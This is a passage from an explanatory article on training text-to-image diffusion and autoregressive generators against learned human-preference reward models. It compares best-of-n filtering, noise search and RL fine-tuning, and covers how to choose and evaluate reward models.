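# Training Text-to-Image Models Against a Learned Model of Human Preference

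## Image generators, reward models and the two uses of a score

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Qwen-Image, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large set of captioned images, which teaches it what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. This does not quite give people what they want, because web images and their captions are noisy, users' prompts look little like captions, and nothing in this first round of training favours the picture a person would pick. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators reviewed tens of thousands of pictures from Stable Diffusion users and marked body problems, such as missing or duplicated limbs, in about 21% of them.

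One way to close the gap is to collect people's choices between images and train a second network to predict those choices. This network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score, which is higher for images that people are more likely to prefer. Developers can leave the generator unchanged, make many images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or they can change the generator's weights so that the first image it makes scores well. Changing the weights is much harder, and in 2023 there was no settled way to do it for the dominant kind of image generator. By 2026 it had become a common stage of training. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such stage for a current model.

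### How noise becomes an image

The dominant kind of image generator is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of a fully open image model from Princeton, reports that most leading text-to-image systems are now diffusion transformers trained with flow matching. People often call these flow models.

Such a model usually works on a latent, a compact grid of numbers that represents a picture, instead of on the pixels themselves. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses each picture into a latent and at the end turns a latent back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers at every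 position. This reduces a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels from about 3.1 million numbers to 262,144.

Training begins by spoiling clean latents. The developer takes a clean latent x₀, draws random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean latent and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the mixture moves in a fixed direction at a fixed speed, and that velocity is simply ε − x₀. The network sees the mixture, the time and the prompt c, and has to output the velocity. Its training loss is the squared error:

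‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

For example, if one number in the latent has a clean value of 0.8, its noise is −0.4, and t is 0.5, then the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Going back half a unit of time along that velocity gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, which is the clean value.

To make a new image, the sampler starts at t = 1 with pure noise, called the seed. The network predicts a velocity, the sampler moves the latent a small distance backwards along it, and this repeats until t reaches 0. With 25 equal steps, each step reduces t by 0.04. In the plain version of this procedure, the seed is the only source of randomness, so the same seed and prompt always give the same image. A developer who wants 64 different images for one prompt therefore draws 64 seeds.

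One step is not enough, even though the path is a straight line, because many clean latents could lie behind the same noisy mixture. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of all their velocities. At t = 1 the mixture carries no information about the picture, so the best prediction points towards the average of every image that fits the prompt. A single full-length step would land on that average, which is a blur. A short step leaves a slightly less noisy latent that fits some images better than others, so the next prediction averages over a narrower set.

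In practice, a few dozen steps are enough. Esser and colleagues compared short runs with 50-step runs from the same seed, using an automatic measure of how well the image matches the prompt. With 5 steps the measure fell by 2.7% to 4.3%, depending on the size of the model; with 20 steps it fell by less than 0.25%, and the largest model lost least. Twenty to fifty steps is therefore a fair range for ordinary use, though practice varies a good deal. Zeng and colleagues used 250 for their controlled experiments. The sample images in *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) include 28-step pictures from a popular open model, FLUX.1-dev, next to 8-step pictures from models that their developers had trained specially for short runs. Each step requires at least one pass through a network with billions of weights, so the number of steps determines most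 of the computation needed to generate an image.

Older diffusion models, including the Stable Diffusion versions used in most of the 2023 experiments, follow the same scheme but mix image and noise along a curved path, and the network typically predicts the noise instead of a velocity. Curved paths take more steps to follow accurately. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey, distinguishes two overlapping terms: flow matching is the training objective, while rectified flow is the effort to make the paths as straight as possible. The survey also reverses the direction of time, with noise at 0 and the image at 1, which flips the sign of the velocity. Papers differ on this convention, so it should be checked before comparing equations.

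Nearly all of these models use classifier-free guidance. The network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, which doubles the computation per step. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two velocities so that the image follows the prompt more closely. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes this as the standard procedure for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A number called the guidance scale controls how much the difference is exaggerated, and Zeng and colleagues set it at 12.

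### Generators that work token by token

A smaller family of generators makes images the way a language model makes text. *SJD++* (2025) lists the usual parts. A tokenizer turns a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes. A transformer predicts the next token from the prompt and the tokens so far, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The tokens typically run left to right and top to bottom. In *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), a picture of 384 by 384 pixels becomes a 27 by 27 grid of 729 tokens.

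As *SNCE* (2026) points out, the training objective is the same one language models use, which is to assign high probability to the true next token given the true tokens so far. This is a little too strict for pictures. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) notes that a token other than the true one may still lead to a plausible picture, and that once the model samples such a token, it has to continue from a sequence unlike those it saw in training.

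Unlike a diffusion model, a token-by-token generator assigns an explicit probability to everything it makes, which is the important difference for reward training. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write the probability of a whole output as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the earlier tokens. For a 729-token image, that means multiplying 729 numbers the transformer has already computed.

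Some models combine features of these families. BLIP3o-NEXT passes the results of its token stage to a diffusion model, which fills in fine detail. *NextStep-1* (2025) drops the fixed vocabulary and has a 14-billion-parameter transformer produce continuous patches one after another, with a small flow-matching process for each. Discrete diffusion models start from a sequence of blank mask tokens and fill in several at a time.

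### Training a reward model on comparisons

People find it hard to give a picture a mark out of ten and mean the same thing by it the next day. Choosing between two pictures is easier, so most reward models learn from choices. Annotators see several images for one prompt and rank them. A ranking of four images yields up to six pairs and a ranking of nine up to 36, each pair with a better and a worse image. The reward model scores both, and its loss for the pair is

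loss = −log σ( score of the better image − score of the worse image )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison. It treats the difference between two scores as a statement of how likely people are to prefer the first image.

If two images for the same prompt score 1.4 and 0.4, the gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people prefer the first image 73% of the time. If the annotator chose the first image, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The gradient is almost three times as large in the second case because the prediction was wrong. If the two scores were equal, the prediction would be 50% and the loss would be 0.69 either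 way.

Only the difference enters the formula. Adding five points to every image for a given prompt would change nothing, so the loss does not fix where zero lies, and it does not settle how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. A landscape at 0.9 and a portrait at 0.3 are not strictly comparable. (Some developers avoid this by collecting absolute marks after all, as Xu and colleagues did for the Qwen model.)

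Xu and colleagues presented Tsinghua University's ImageReward in 2023 as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation. They selected 10,000 prompts, covering the range of topics, from 1.8 million that real users had given to Stable Diffusion, and took four to nine existing images for each. Annotators from a professional labelling company first rated each image on seven-point scales for match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality. They then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. After the team removed invalid prompts, 8,878 remained, with 136,892 compared pairs, or about fifteen per prompt.

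The instructions given to annotators partly determine what these rankings measure. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness should usually outweigh match with the prompt. The instructions for pairwise labelling in the 2026 Qwen report put match with the prompt first, then freedom from structural distortion, then texture and beauty. Two reward models trained on human preferences can therefore disagree about a beautiful picture that leaves out half of what the user asked for.

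The scoring network is BLIP, an existing model that relates images to text, with a small added output layer that produces the score. When all its layers were trained, it quickly overfitted, memorising the training comparisons and getting worse at predicting new ones. Freezing 70% of BLIP's transformer layers, so that training could change only the rest, worked best. Accuracy rose slowly with more data, from 63.07% with a thousand training prompts to 65.14% with eight thousand.

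ImageReward chose the same image as the annotator on 65.14% of 6,399 held-out pairs, which came from 466 prompts. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP, a widely used measure of how well an image matches a text, scored 54.82%, and BLIP without the preference training scored 57.76%. People also disagree about which image is better. On a separate set of 40 prompts, two annotators picked the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. ImageReward agreed with an individual annotator 65.3% of the time. It therefore predicted one annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would have, and a model could hardly score much higher on labels of this kind.

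Pairwise comparison is also a hard test, since the two images are often close in quality. Given eight images for a prompt, ImageReward's top choice was the annotators' favourite 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. It ranked their least favourite last 49.1% of the time, so it seems to have been better at identifying the worst image than the best.

Xu and colleagues acknowledged limits in their data. Each prompt went to a single annotator, so each ranking depended on one person's taste, although quality inspectors checked the work. The prompts came from enthusiasts in the early months of Stable Diffusion, who often strung together phrases such as "highly detailed" and "8k", so they differ from ordinary requests.

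### Filtering and fine-tuning

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n filtering, which means generating n images for a prompt from different seeds and keeping the one with the highest score. The generator does not change, so filtering can only return an image it would have produced anyway with the right seed. Filtering still works well. Xu and colleagues had ImageReward and other methods each choose three images from pools of 9, 25 or 64, then asked annotators to rank the choices. ImageReward's choices beat random ones in 77.1% of comparisons and CLIP's in 69.3%.

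A model that takes 28 steps with guidance runs its network 56 times for one image. Best-of-64 filtering therefore needs 3,584 network runs, plus 64 runs of the reward model, for every new prompt. Xu and colleagues complained that generating first and filtering afterwards is computationally demanding and inefficient in real applications, and they wanted a generator that gives a good image in one try or very few.

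Reward fine-tuning is any change to the generator's weights meant to raise the reward model's score of its images. Most of the extra work happens before release, and generating an image afterwards takes the same computation as it did without fine-tuning. Language-model developers already used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the probability of outputs that the reward model scores highly and so requires knowing how probable each output was. For a language model, that probability is the product of the token probabilities, but a diffusion model produces an image through many denoising steps and gives no comparable probability for the result. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem with ReFL, a method that uses the reward model's gradient instead, and other groups found other solutions.

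Nearly all of these methods need some protection against drift, because a generator trained to raise a score can lose much of what it learned in its initial training. A KL penalty is a term in the training objective that grows as the generator's distribution of images moves away from that of the reference model, which is the generator before reward fine-tuning. For a flow model, this term can be as simple as the one in the Qwen report, which is the squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict for the same noisy latent.

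Many experiments also train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the generator, while the original weights stay fixed. This takes far less memory than training the whole network, and switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so the KL penalty does not require storing a second full copy. Xu and colleagues observed in 2026 that researchers had tested reinforcement learning on diffusion models mainly with such adapters, and had done much less work on training all the weights at scale with several reward models at once.

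## Deciding between filtering and training

A developer with a reward model can start filtering immediately without risking damage to the generator. But filtering multiplies the cost of every request, so at some volume a single training run becomes cheaper. Training may also be needed for prompts where the generator almost never makes a correct image, since filtering can only select from the images it makes.

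### What the best of n images is worth

If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 8 images scores, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 scores 2.34 above it. The extra 56 images add only 0.92 standard deviations. If every seed gives nearly the same picture, the standard deviation is small and filtering gains little, however many images are generated.

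| Images per request | Expected best score, in standard deviations | Upper limit on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate against one ordinary image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98% |

These gains are in the score, which people only partly agree with. If score and preference are jointly normal, ImageReward's 65% agreement with annotators corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, so an annotator would rate the best of 8 only about 0.65 standard deviations above the average image. On the same assumption, a person would prefer the filter's choice to a random image 69% of the time with 9 candidates, 74% with 25 and 78% with 64. These rates are close to the 77.1% that Xu and colleagues measured, although their test used the top three images from each pool instead of the top one. ImageReward's choices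 also won 69.8% of comparisons against a visual-appeal predictor's choices and 65.8% against BLIP's.

Filtering can move the output only so far from what the generator normally makes. Take an image that scores higher than a fraction u of the generator's images for the same prompt. The filter returns it only if the other n − 1 images all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could have been any of the n draws. Filtering therefore makes this image n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and no image becomes more than n times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the images the filter returns. Among those images the average of log u is −1/n, so

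KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This holds exactly only if no two images tie. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that the formula is in general an upper limit, though earlier work on language models had treated it as an equality. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. A filter can at most make the good output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. Ties also matter for images when the score is simply pass or fail. Beirami and colleagues note that the derivation of the same limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

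Beirami and colleagues also proved the win-rate limit of n/(n + 1), where a win means a higher score from the reward model. They cite several language-model studies in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For small n, filtering is therefore a strong competitor to training and should be the baseline against which training is compared.

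### Searching for better starting noise

Best-of-n filtering draws each seed independently and uses the scores only at the end. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two methods that use the scores along the way. In zero-order search, the sampler starts from one seed, makes a few slightly altered copies, turns each into an image and continues from the copy whose image scored highest. In search over paths, the sampler denoises several seeds part of the way, makes several versions of each by adding a little fresh noise, and denoises these to a lower noise level than before. It scores the clean image the model predicts from each version, keeps the best few, and repeats the process until no noise remains.

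Ma and colleagues tested all three search methods on FLUX.1-dev with 200 prompts and a search budget of 2,880 network runs, enough to generate 96 images at 30 steps each. Best-of-n did slightly better than the two local methods. With ImageReward as the selecting score, it raised the average ImageReward score from 0.97 to 1.58, compared with about 1.50 for each of the others. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model that was not used for selection, also graded the images out of 100. It gave 84.3 without search, 87.1 for best-of-n and just over 86 for the others. Ma and colleagues attribute best-of-n's lead to the local methods having to improve gradually on a mediocre start.

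The choice of score made more difference. Selecting for visual appeal raised the appeal score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIP's measure of match with the prompt from 0.71 to 0.69, and selecting with CLIP lowered the appeal score to 5.68. Selecting by each image's average rank on three scores gave the best grade from Gemini, 88.2. The drops in appeal and prompt match were small because the unchanged generator still made every image.

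Search can also make up for a smaller generator. PixArt-Σ matched the ImageReward score of FLUX.1-dev, a much larger model, and got a slightly higher grade from Gemini with about 9% of the computation, search included. Developers can also train a model and then filter its output. Ma and colleagues applied search to a version of SDXL, an older Stable Diffusion model, that other researchers had trained directly on human comparisons. Training had raised its score on PickScore, another reward model, from 22.39 to 22.54, and search with a budget of about 32 images raised it to 23.54. The gain from search is overstated, however, because PickScore was one of the scores used for selection.

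Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, extend the search to the noise added at every denoising step. Their method works even for scores that have no gradient. Such methods have their own settings, and *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) acknowledges that search needs more tuning than training-based methods.

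If the reward model does have a gradient, the sampler can use it to improve the noise directly. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, start from a random seed ε, generate an image, and change the seed in the direction that raises the image's score:

ε ← ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃ + λ₄R₄ ]

The four R terms are the image's scores from ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 (a third preference model) and CLIP, each with a weight λ, and η is the step size. K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2, where d is the number of values in the noise, is largest when the noise has the typical length of random Gaussian noise. Without such a term, the noise could drift to values absent from the generator's training, and the images could degrade. After 50 updates, the method returns the highest-scoring image it has produced.

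Sending a gradient back through dozens of denoising steps is slow and unstable, and earlier methods of this kind took 10 to 40 minutes per image. Eyring and colleagues cut this to between 20 and 50 seconds by using generators, such as SD-Turbo, that other developers had trained to make an image in a single step. In a study with paid online raters, SD-Turbo with optimised noise won 77% of comparisons against SD-Turbo alone and over 60% against SDXL at 50 steps. On tests of whether objects had the requested colours, SD-Turbo scored 0.55 alone, 0.72 with selection among seeds and 0.78 with optimised noise. Training SDXL on human comparisons raised its score on the same test from 0.64 to 0.68, while optimised noise raised the score of the one-step version of SDXL from 0.61 to 0.78. Training gained much less on this test, but it adds no computation when generating each image.

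Neither selection nor noise optimisation did much to improve the positioning of objects. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check images generated from short prompts, such as a request for a cup to the left of an umbrella. With optimised noise, SD-Turbo's success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.82 on prompts with two objects and from 0.38 to 0.60 on counting, but only from 0.07 to 0.12 on position. Eyring and colleagues suspected that the reward models were part of the cause, and later evidence supports them. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reward models score the same image with a true and a false caption. On two tests of spatial relations, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP all scored the true caption higher between 49% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance, so a search guided by these scores has almost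 no information about whether the cup is on the left.

### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose that training costs as much as generating 15 million images, that the trained model's first image is as good as the best of 8 from the untrained model, and that running the reward model costs nothing. A filter with n = 8 makes seven extra images for each request, so training pays for itself after

15,000,000 / 7 ≈ 2.1 million requests

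After three weeks, a service with 100,000 requests a day has handled enough of them to justify training. A design team with 1,000 a day would need almost six years. It would surely have moved to another generator by then, so it should filter.

The break-even point depends heavily on n. It rises to 5 million requests if the trained model only matches the best of 4 images, and falls to about 240,000 if it matches the best of 64. A filter can also save compute by abandoning poor candidates early. Xu and colleagues found that with 40 denoising steps, ImageReward could generally tell good seeds from bad ones only after about step 30. Stopping the seven rejected candidates there would reduce the extra compute per request from 7 images' worth to 5.25 and move the break-even point to about 2.9 million requests. Judging them sooner would save more, but *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step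 Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) points out that images from very short runs are often still noisy, and most scorers work reliably only on clean images.

The assumption that matters most is that some affordable n matches the trained model at all.

### What training adds beyond selection

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested that assumption one skill at a time. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public LoRA adapter for it, which other researchers had trained with Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the scores of several images for the same prompt. The reward came from GenEval's object detector. The published GenEval score had risen from 0.63 to 0.95, which people generally took to mean that the model had learned to compose scenes.

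They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, using the same 32 seeds for the trained and untrained models. None of these prompts were in the adapter's training set. An image counted as correct only if the detector found exactly the right number of each object, with the right colours and positions. This is stricter than GenEval's official rule, which accepts extra objects. The success rate under the stricter rule was 0.51 before training and 0.91 after.

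The measure they compared is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images for a prompt are correct, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. With 2 correct images out of 32, pass@8 is 0.44. A filter that uses the same detector to choose among k images would succeed exactly that often, so pass@k measures what filtering can achieve under that judge.

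| Skill | Prompts | Correct at first try, untrained | Correct at first try, trained | Untrained images needed to match one trained image | pass@32, untrained | pass@32, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 99 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 80 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 94 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
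| Spatial relations | 100 | 0.16 | 0.94 | more than 128 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Two coloured objects | 100 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the untrained model could already solve almost every prompt if it had enough tries. Training made the correct image come up at the first attempt, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening, but filtering 4 to 10 images from the untrained model worked as well. On spatial relations, training produced correct images for prompts that the untrained model had never solved in 32 tries, which they call unlocking. With 128 images per prompt, the untrained model solved 89% of relation prompts, while the trained model's first image was right 94% of the time. Prompts with two coloured objects fell in between. Over the whole benchmark, one image from the trained model matched 31 from the untrained model, but this overall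 figure doesn't describe any of the six skills individually.

They also calculated how much of the improvement a filter would recover, giving it no extra credit on prompts where it beat the trained model. Choosing among 8 untrained images recovered 90% of the gain on the five skills other than relations, and 41% on relations. With 32 images, the figures were 97% and 63%. Relations accounted for 35% of the total gain, so a developer could get most of the measured improvement by filtering a modest number of images per prompt.

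The untrained model failed all 32 tries on each of 31 ordinary relation prompts. For a dog to the right of a tie, for example, it usually drew a dog wearing the tie; the detector found both objects in 30 of 32 images, but never in the requested arrangement. When Zhang and Liu raised the number of tries to 128, the model drew both objects in 28% of the images for these prompts, but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. The trained model solved the same prompts 93% of the time, about as often as relation prompts that the untrained model had sometimes solved. On the other skills, the prompts that were hard before training mostly remained the harder ones afterward. The relation results are good evidence that training changed how the model lays out a scene, since only making existing successes more frequent would have left the hardest relation prompts with a lower success rate than the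 others.

Their explanation is that Flow-GRPO can teach the model only what differs between the images it compares. For each prompt, it compares a group of 24 images and makes the better ones more likely. For a relation prompt, an image with both objects present but wrongly arranged earned 0.75, and a fully correct one earned 1. A group with no correct arrangement could therefore teach the model to draw both objects, but not where to put them. If the model gets a prompt right once in a hundred tries, 79% of groups contain no correct image. The model also cannot widen its own search, because the sampler fixes the amount of random noise.

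Successes on other prompts can still help, because all prompts share the same weights. If the model generally ignores the words "left of", correcting this for a cup and an umbrella also helps with a dog and a tie. Zhang and Liu argue that this transfer requires a weakness common to many prompts, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in the training set. Relations met all three conditions and made up 41% of the training prompts. This explanation is plausible, but they did not directly check whether the updates from different prompts point the same way. The four sharpened skills also had almost no unsolved prompts left, so their results cannot show that training is unable to solve new prompts for those skills.

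A public adapter trained without the KL penalty reached almost the same score, 0.92, but failed on different prompts. On "a purple bear", the adapter trained with the penalty failed every time because it kept drawing a purple toy that the detector classed as a teddy bear, while the one trained without it drew a purple animal and passed all 32 times. But without the penalty, all the images had the same pale background, and the success rate fell more than 0.1 below the untrained model's on ten prompts, compared with one prompt with the penalty. On "a white sandwich", the untrained model succeeded 9 times in 32, the adapter trained with the penalty 27 times, and the one trained without it once.

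Text rendering showed both effects within one skill. Zhang and Liu tested another Flow-GRPO adapter, trained with a reward from software that reads text in images, on 200 prompts that each asked for a quoted phrase. The share of phrases spelled exactly right on the first try rose from 0.19 to 0.64. The untrained model could match that rate if given 12 tries per prompt. But pass@32 also rose, from 0.79 to 0.97. Of the 42 phrases that the untrained model had never spelled correctly in 32 tries, the trained model spelled 37 correctly at least once. The increase in pass@32 was largest for long phrases, where the untrained model had failed most often.

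To see which effect comes first, they trained their own adapters on a single GPU, leaving 20 of the 80 object types out of training. A run on all skills with 14,000 images took 27 GPU-hours and raised first-try success on unseen GenEval prompts from 0.51 to 0.56. Drawing one extra image from the untrained model would have matched that gain. A longer run trained only on relations. After 26,000 images, its gain was also equivalent to only one or two extra draws. After 78,000 images, first-try success had risen from 0.17 to 0.53 on prompts whose objects were both in the training set, and from 0.17 to 0.40 where neither was. On prompts that the untrained model had never solved, the trained model succeeded 45% of the time with familiar objects and 14% with unfamiliar ones. Another 17,000 images changed little. A short training run may therefore raise the reward without improving on what a very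 small filter could achieve.

These results come from one base model and one training algorithm, with a single training seed for each controlled run. No human rated the images. For GenEval, the same object detector supplied the reward, selected the filtered images and scored the results, so its mistakes count as successes for both methods. The study did not test whether the same division between skills appears with a learned preference score, the kind of reward most relevant here.

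A scorer that cannot distinguish left from right cannot select the correct arrangement or reward it during training, so filtering and training may both fail to improve spatial relations. Su and colleagues used one preference-trained reward model, which they had also trained to check captions, for both filtering and training. Choosing the best of 50 images brought SD-Turbo to 64.5% on GenEval, and reinforcement learning brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 61.5% after 50 rounds. Because the generators differ, these results do not show whether filtering or training produces the larger gain.

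A developer can run Zhang and Liu's test on the untrained model before paying for training. Generating 32 images for each of 553 prompts produces 17,696 images, at about 0.1% of the training cost assumed in the break-even example. When pass@8 is already high, the choice depends on the number of requests. If 32 images rarely include a correct one, filtering more images per prompt will be expensive and may still fail, and training is worth trying if many prompts share the same weakness.

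## Choosing a reward model to train against

A developer who decides to train usually has a reward model already, because filtering needs one too. But a reward model that works well for filtering can work badly for training. Its errors harm a filter only if the unchanged generator makes an image that gets the wrong score. Suppose the reward model scores garish images far too highly, and one in 10,000 of the generator's images is garish. Best-of-8 filtering makes no image more than eight times as likely, so at most 8 requests in 10,000 return a garish image. Training has no such limit, because each update makes high-scoring images more common. The next batch then has more garish images to reward, and eventually they may be most of what the generator produces.

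A very large amount of preference data does not prevent this. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between images without knowing which models made them. They then trained FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters, against that reward model's score alone. The score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. Even at the best checkpoint, an AI judge preferred the trained model's image to the original model's only 50.7% of the time. With PickScore as the reward, the figure was 46.1%. The figures for a second generator, Ideogram 4, were much lower, at 26.6% with the Arena reward model and 33.4% with PickScore.

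### What to check in a candidate

Most papers report a reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons. These comparisons usually pair images from different generators, whereas training compares images that one generator made for the same prompt, which are harder to tell apart. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) found that automatic judges agreed with people up to 12% less often on pairs from the same generator.

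The scores also have to differ between images for the same prompt. As Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *CANDOR*, GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so only these differences affect the update. But if the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, 24 nearly identical scores become full-sized advantages that are mostly noise. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a reward model and dealt with this problem by skipping groups whose standard deviation fell below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

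Training will also produce images unlike those the scorer learned from. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested older scorers on newer images. PickScore matched people's choices on 79.8% of pairs from HPDv2, a test set with no generator newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 65.6% of pairs from HPDv3, which adds newer generators and real photographs. HPSv2's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.3%. After hundreds of updates, a generator's images may differ even more from the scorer's training data.

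Three practical properties narrow the choice:

- **Differentiability.** Some training methods need the reward gradient. A network that turns pixels into a number can supply one, but a scorer that writes its verdict in words can't easily do so, because picking each word is a discrete choice.
- **Resolution.** HPSv3 learned from images resized to 448 by 448 pixels. Reducing a picture of 1024 by 1024 to that size leaves 19% of its pixels, so small lettering and fine texture may disappear before scoring starts.
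- **Cost per call.** One run by Ban and colleagues produced 1,152 images per round for 150 rounds, or 172,800 images to score. A scorer that rates images singly runs 24 times for a group of 24. One that compares two at a time needs 276 comparisons to cover every pair, and 552 if it judges each pair in both orders to cancel a bias towards the first image.

### How far people agree, and which people

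Annotators in the 2023 ImageReward data agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, which puts the highest accuracy a model could reach somewhere between 65.3% and 77.7%. If a share p of people prefer the first image in a pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches one person with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, 65.3% agreement would mean p = 0.777, and the best possible model would score 77.7%. If people were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best possible model would score 65.3%.

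ImageReward's 65.1% is at the bottom of that range, and later models have barely improved on it. On the same test, HPSv3 reached 66.8% with a far larger network and about ten times as many comparisons, and the best model in Ma, Shui and colleagues' comparison reached 67.5%. This suggests the ceiling is near the lower end of the range, although these models learned partly from other people's choices and might do better if trained on labels from the test's annotators. The test may also be slightly easier than the rest of the data, because Xu and colleagues built it from the work of annotators who agreed more often with the researchers.

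Agreement among annotators depends heavily on who they are and which pairs the developers keep. It averaged 59.9% in HPDv2 and 76.5% in HPDv3. For most of HPDv3, annotators first had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs, and 9 to 19 people then judged each pair. In MMRB2, agreement on text-to-image pairs is 95.3%, but only because Hu and colleagues removed pairs where ratings were far apart or close to neutral. They had also discarded easy pairs, on which nine AI judges nearly always agreed. An accuracy of 70% on MMRB2 therefore leaves much more room for improvement than 66% on the ImageReward test.

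A single score also merges the preferences of people who want different things. If 60% of people prefer a photograph for some prompt and 40% a painting, the Bradley-Terry model gives the photograph a score 0.41 higher. Training against that score pushes the generator towards photographs for everyone, including the 40% who prefer paintings. None of these scores comes from a random sample of the public, either. Most of ImageReward's annotators had at least a college education. PickScore was trained on the choices of people using an image generator. HPSv3 combines judgments from screened annotators with choices made by users of Midjourney, a commercial image service popular with artists. Arena's voters visited its site between April 2025 and June 2026.

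### Scorers built on CLIP and BLIP

CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and scores the match by how similar the two vectors are. PickScore and HPSv2, both from 2023, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, about 584,000 compared pairs for PickScore and 798,000 for HPSv2. ImageReward starts from BLIP and combines image and text features before it produces a score. All three are small, fast and differentiable, so researchers still use them widely.

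*MJ-Bench*, an earlier benchmark, found that small scorers gave better feedback on prompt match and image quality than open vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. On recent images this has reversed. Kan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model with no preference training, agreed with people on 66.3% of MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, while PickScore, a small scorer, agreed on 57.6%. PickScore was still ahead on GenAI-Bench, an older set of comparisons, by 70.0% to 63.3%.

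The small scorers are reasonably good at detecting what is in a picture but poor at detecting how it is arranged. Su and colleagues, who found these scorers close to chance on spatial relations, also tested other skills. When the false caption added an object or attribute that was not in the image, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored the true caption higher 82% to 96% of the time. When both captions used the same words in a different order, as in the Winoground test, accuracy was 54% to 57%.

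### Vision-language models with a score

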